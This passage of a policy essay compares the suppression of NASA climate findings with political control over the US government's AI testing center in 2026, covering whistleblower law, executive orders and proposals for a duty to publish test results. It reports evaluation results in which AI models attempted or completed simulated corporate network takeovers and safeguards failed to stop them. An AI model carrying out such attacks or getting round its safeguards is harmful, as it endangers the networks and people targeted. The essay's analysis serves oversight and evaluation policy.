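- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

A misleading press release is therefore not enough by itself. NASA scientists can argue that distorting a release violates the agency's duty under the Space Act to disseminate results. Scientists at an agency without a similar duty may have to show an abuse of authority or a real danger, which is harder.

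The law protects a person who reports censorship, but it does not oblige the agency to publish the finding or approve an interview. It also does not protect public disclosure of classified information, or of anything whose release a statute specifically prohibits. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) that an agency's own secrecy rules do not by themselves remove protection. That ruling addresses much of the Government Accountability Project's concern that NASA could use the vague label "sensitive but unclassified" to silence whistleblowers.

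An employee who suffers retaliation usually complains first to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, and can then take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. A president cannot repeal the law but can weaken the bodies that enforce it. In 2025 President Trump removed the special counsel and a member of the board. For several months afterward, the board had too few members to decide appeals.

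### Job protection for career staff

Most career employees can challenge a dismissal before the same board, and the agency has to show misconduct, poor performance or another good reason. In January 2025 Trump ordered a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career staff in jobs that influence policy. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, completed the rules in February 2026 and estimated that they would affect about 50,000 positions. Employees in these positions lose the right to appeal a dismissal to the board.

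The administration argues that elected presidents need staff who will carry out their policies, and that existing procedures make it too hard to remove those who perform badly or resist. The January 2025 order does not require employees to support the president personally or politically, but it makes failing to implement his policies faithfully grounds for dismissal. Unions and other critics object that managers could use the category to dismiss experts for unwelcome advice.

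The critics have the stronger case on scientists, because the whistleblower statute excludes jobs that the government classifies as policy-making. A scientist whose job is reclassified this way can therefore lose both the right to appeal a dismissal and the right to take a retaliation complaint to the special counsel. The administration responds that agencies must set up their own protections against retaliation, but this leaves the accused agency to judge the complaint. The category should not include a scientist who only runs experiments, but it might include the head of a research institute who also advises on policy.

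### Scientific integrity policies and the 2025 order

Scientific integrity policies are agencies' written rules against political interference in how staff conduct, report and discuss research. President Obama called for them in a March 2009 memorandum, and his science adviser, John Holdren, sent agencies detailed instructions in December 2010. The instructions extended the main points of NASA's policy to the whole government. Scientists could discuss their official work with reporters after coordinating with their supervisor and press office, and press officers could never direct them to alter findings. NASA's *Ensuring Scientific Integrity at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2011) cited the 2006 media rule as one of the agency's safeguards.

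Neither memorandum gave scientists a right they could enforce in court, and agencies could still tighten control. In 2018 the Interior Department began requiring its Geological Survey scientists to get approval before agreeing to interviews, according to The Scientist's *Trump Admin Restricts Federal Scientists Talking with Reporters*.

President Biden had agencies strengthen their integrity policies. Trump reversed this on 23 May 2025 with an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It reinstated the policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office, until agencies wrote new ones. The order requires federal science to be reproducible, transparent about error and uncertainty, open to negative results and free of conflicts of interest, among other standards. The administration argued that public trust in science had fallen and that agencies had misused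 science. It cited, for example, the use of an extreme, unlikely emissions scenario to predict the effects of warming.

Few scientists would dispute the order's standards, but thousands signed an open letter against it, mainly because of who enforces them. Each agency head must put a "senior appointee", normally a political appointee, in charge of investigating violations and correcting scientific information. The order also tells agencies to accommodate dissenting scientific views, which could help a scientist in Hansen's position. But an appointee who dislikes a finding can almost always point to some uncertainty that its authors did not stress enough. The appointee would face the same conflict of duties as the political appointees in NASA's press office.

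### The Commerce Department and NIST

The Commerce Department, which runs the US government's AI testing center, adopted its public communications order, DAO 219-1, in 2008. The order also applies to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sets separate rules for statements about basic and applied research. Managers may review these statements but may not reject them because of the findings' policy implications. A statement that also discusses policy, budgets or management loses this protection, so a scientist who adds a recommendation to a finding needs a different kind of approval.

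Donaghy and colleagues gave the Commerce order 77 points out of 100, one fewer than NASA's policy. It lost points for requiring approval of some media contacts, but did better than NASA's on informing staff of their whistleblower rights. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Grading Government Transparency* (2015) later gave NIST's media policy a B+ and NASA's a B. Under these written policies, NIST scientists had about as much freedom to speak as Hansen's colleagues. The 2025 order on science targeted Biden-era policies, so it did not by itself displace DAO 219-1, but the secretary of commerce can replace that policy at any time.

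Events at NOAA show that the department's written rules can offer little protection. In 2020 Craig McLean lost his post as chief scientist the day after he sent NOAA's scientific integrity policy to new political appointees, Nexus Media News reported. In mid-2025 NOAA staff described verbal orders and self-censorship to BBC Science Focus for its article *'It's just chaos!'*. Verbal orders are hard to challenge under any of these protections, because an employee first has to prove that someone gave them. Hansen's institute could prove the verbal orders it received because its press coordinator took notes.

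## Whether the NASA case applies to government AI testing staff

AI safety institutes test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also write guidance on testing and check whether a model's safeguards work. An international network of these bodies has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

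The US institute is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

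Companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

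### What happened at CAISSI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department announced that Chris Fall would direct the center, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported. He replaced Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed Burns four days into the job. The article attributes the removal partly to antipathy toward Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, but the motive is not on the record.

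On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency run it, and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

A week later Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that officials had told CAISSI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order ("White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow"). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the sources were unnamed and that the *Journal* identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed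 nor denied the instruction. CAISSI was to keep testing models internally.

CAISI has continued to publish some research, contrary to later accounts that it stopped. In July it released a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint report with the UK's institute on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The center's publications page at NIST also includes new guidance on testing and an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The page shows no recent assessment of a US model, but it also shows none from the year before the reported order, when the center's published assessments covered the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The order may have stopped reports that were about to appear, or it may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

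Fall resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and an official said the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting director of CAISI, which still had no permanent head in early November.

Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August five Democratic senators sent a letter asking which agencies were responsible for evaluating models and what role CAISSI played (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of web pages about testing agreements and the blocking of reports. Khanna relied on press coverage for these claims, and wrote in one paragraph that Fall had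 resigned and in another that Fall had been ousted.

The latest reports concern who supervises the staff. On 12 October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, in which an unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the White House arrangement was informal, citing two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

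No current or former staff member publicly alleges being silenced in any of these accounts. Hansen made his charge under his own name, and investigators could check it against emails.

The coverage of CAISSI does not compare it with Hansen's case, so the comparison is an inference. It holds only if political officials control what CAISSI releases and have a motive to shape it, and the staff have no adequate way around them. NASA's remedy carries over only if, in addition, binding rules can help.

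### Who controls what CAISSI releases

Political control is the easiest part to establish because it doesn't depend on the anonymous sources. The president appoints NIST's director, who is also running CAISSI, and no published rule reserves decisions about the center's reports for career staff. The anonymous sources also say that officials have used this control and that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center around April.

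The July reports are evidence against the claim that the White House has silenced CAISI, because they are detailed and cover cyber abilities, the subject that supposedly worried officials most. But officials can also control releases selectively. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with two named US models that were several months old. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes the strongest US models only as an unnamed group. The anonymity could reflect a political instruction or a promise of confidentiality to the companies.

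### Whether officials have a motive to shape the findings

At NASA the suspected motive was to protect the president's position on climate. The motives at CAISSI conflict. Its official mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. Evidence that a leading US model is dangerous would make that harder, while evidence that Chinese models are worse would help. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

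The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, so it might have welcomed a damaging report on one of the company's models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

Officials have real motives to interfere with CAISSI's findings, but that isn't evidence that anyone has. NASA's investigators could compare scientists' drafts with the edited releases, whereas nobody has produced a CAISSI finding that an official altered. The July results also weren't especially convenient for an official trying to flatter US companies, since CAISSI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a US model released only four months earlier. Khanna also cited a report that CAISSI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda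 and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish them "as appropriate". Leaving those out spares Chinese models criticism, which such an official would not want. The possible motives conflict too much to predict which findings would be altered or withheld.

### Whether staff have another way to be heard

CAISSI's staff are worse off than Hansen in getting their findings published and checked. NASA's disputed climate findings mostly still reached journals, and outside scientists could check them against public data. A CAISSI tester often works on an unreleased model under a confidential agreement, and may be unable to submit a paper without permission from both the company and the government. If the work becomes part of the classified process, disclosing it publicly can be a crime.

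Hansen was also famous and had long been a director. CAISI's last two directors served four days and three months, respectively. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and is well known in the field, but few people outside it would recognize his name. Whistleblower law might protect an AI tester better than it would have protected a NASA scientist reporting a misleading press release, because it is easier to argue that a model that can attack hospitals is a substantial danger to public safety. The law would protect the tester's job but would not get the test result published.

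The public can learn about US models from other sources, which is the best reason to doubt that this matters. The UK AI Security Institute reported its tests of an Anthropic model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges. It was the first to complete a simulated takeover of a corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. Transformer found that, in documents accompanying their new models, OpenAI and Anthropic had listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI.

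So if CAISSI stays silent, the public can still learn about dangers in American products, but Americans must depend on a foreign government and the companies themselves for that news. CAISSI's staff would also still have no way to correct an official statement they knew to be wrong.

### The UK institute and closeness to government

The UK institute regularly publishes results, including cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it has also cited tests from 2025 that it had kept internal. Its openness does not come from stronger legal powers, since it is part of the government and has no direct regulatory powers, like CAISI. It does have more than three times CAISI's staff and, by Transformer's count, almost six times the money. (The Associated Press put the gap at eight times because it left out a loan that Transformer included.) Ministers could presumably restrict what the institute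 publishes.

Its staff are also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of its communications intelligence agency as interim director. This supports one of the two views ABC News reported, that moving CAISSI toward the White House could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI could use the influence. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the decision.

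Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The optimists could also be right, since an adviser can gain private influence while losing the freedom to publish. The UK case shows that testers can work closely with leaders and still publish, but British officials were not reported to be telling their testers to stop. The stated reason for the October move was better coordination, which does not require White House officials to approve public reports. If they gain that power, the critics have the better case.

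### Secrecy and the duty to publish

NASA's inspector general could judge the press office's conduct against the Space Act. CAISSI appears to have no equivalent statute. Its official mandate covers evaluations, voluntary agreements and guidelines, but includes no duty to publish. Transformer reported in July that its responsibilities were "not currently codified". The Commerce Department's communications order helps a scientist who wants to give a talk, but it does not require the department to release a test.

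The administration's framework for voluntary testing might include rules on publication, but the public cannot check. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration declined in November to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

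A duty copied from NASA would not work unchanged for AI testing staff, because their findings, unlike temperature records, can help an attacker. A report on an AI model could reveal an unfixed software flaw or a method for getting past safeguards. Withholding those details is reasonable, but it would count as suppression under the definition that fits the NASA case, because the reason is unrelated to the quality of the finding. For AI tests, the definition needs an exception for details that would help an attacker.

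That exception can be narrow. In the Kimi K3 report, CAISI and its UK partner disclosed that the model completed the simulated network takeover in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It never gained full control of its target in 41 tests on flaws in Chrome's software, while the strongest US models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. The institutes also warned that the simulated network had no active defenders. These disclosures show how dangerous the model is without explaining how to carry out an attack. The institutes published them four days before Moonshot's deadline to make the model freely downloadable, when a warning was most useful.

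Two other objections to binding rules are harder to answer. NASA had written rules in 2005, but its press office ignored them. And because companies volunteer for testing, a strict duty to publish might lead them to withdraw. Rules would therefore need an enforcer outside the chain of command, and probably a law requiring companies to submit to testing.

### An example

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased US model and finds that it takes over a simulated corporate network in eight of ten attempts, partly by using an unpatched browser flaw. The company plans to release the model in three weeks, and a political appointee tells the staff to hold the report until after the launch. Currently, the appointee does not have to give a reason, and the public may not hear about the finding.

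If CAISI had a duty to publish, with narrow exceptions, it would have to issue a report by the release date. It could leave out the browser flaw and the attack code, but would have to give the success rate and say whether the safeguards worked. This duty would change the outcome most, because silence would no longer be the default. An appointee could still claim that the success rate itself would help attackers.

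If the law also required written reasons for withholding, the appointee would have to sign a statement naming the exception that allowed each omission. Protecting a product launch would not qualify, so the appointee would have to release the figure or file a false reason that an inspector general could later find. NASA's investigators, by contrast, had to reconstruct oral orders from notes and memories.

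An appeal would let a tester challenge the claim about attackers before the launch. NASA's appeals end in the administrator's office. A similar process at CAISI might end with the officials who ordered the delay, so the reviewers would need to be independent of the Commerce Department and the White House. They would also need security clearances and would have to decide within days.

Confidential reporting would give the relevant congressional committees the full result, including the browser flaw. Members could question the company and the appointee while there was still time to delay the release. It would not warn hospitals and banks, and a committee led by the president's party might do nothing. But it would still work when secrecy is fully justified, and in those cases the public has no other check.

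### Bills in Congress and evaluation outside government

In July 2026 Transformer described two proposals that would strengthen CAISSI, but its descriptions mentioned none of these four terms. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Legal status would make CAISSI harder to abolish, but a law that only codified its current work would leave publication optional. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million and move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department, where it would license outside organizations to audit models. Companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

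The five senators asked about an appeal for companies whose models the government restricts, but not one for testers. They also asked the administration for an unclassified reply with a classified annex, a format that would suit reports on dangerous models.

Another option is to rely less on government testers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh argued that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so a new agency might not escape political pressure.

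Neutral assignment would keep a company from choosing an auditor likely to be lenient, which is a real weakness of private auditing. A White House official would also find it harder to silence several private firms than one small office. But the clearinghouse would be federal, so an administration could pressure it when it accredits or assigns auditors. Private auditors would also still need access to the models. If a company can demand the right to approve the report in return for that access, then the company, rather than the government, can withhold findings about the product being tested.
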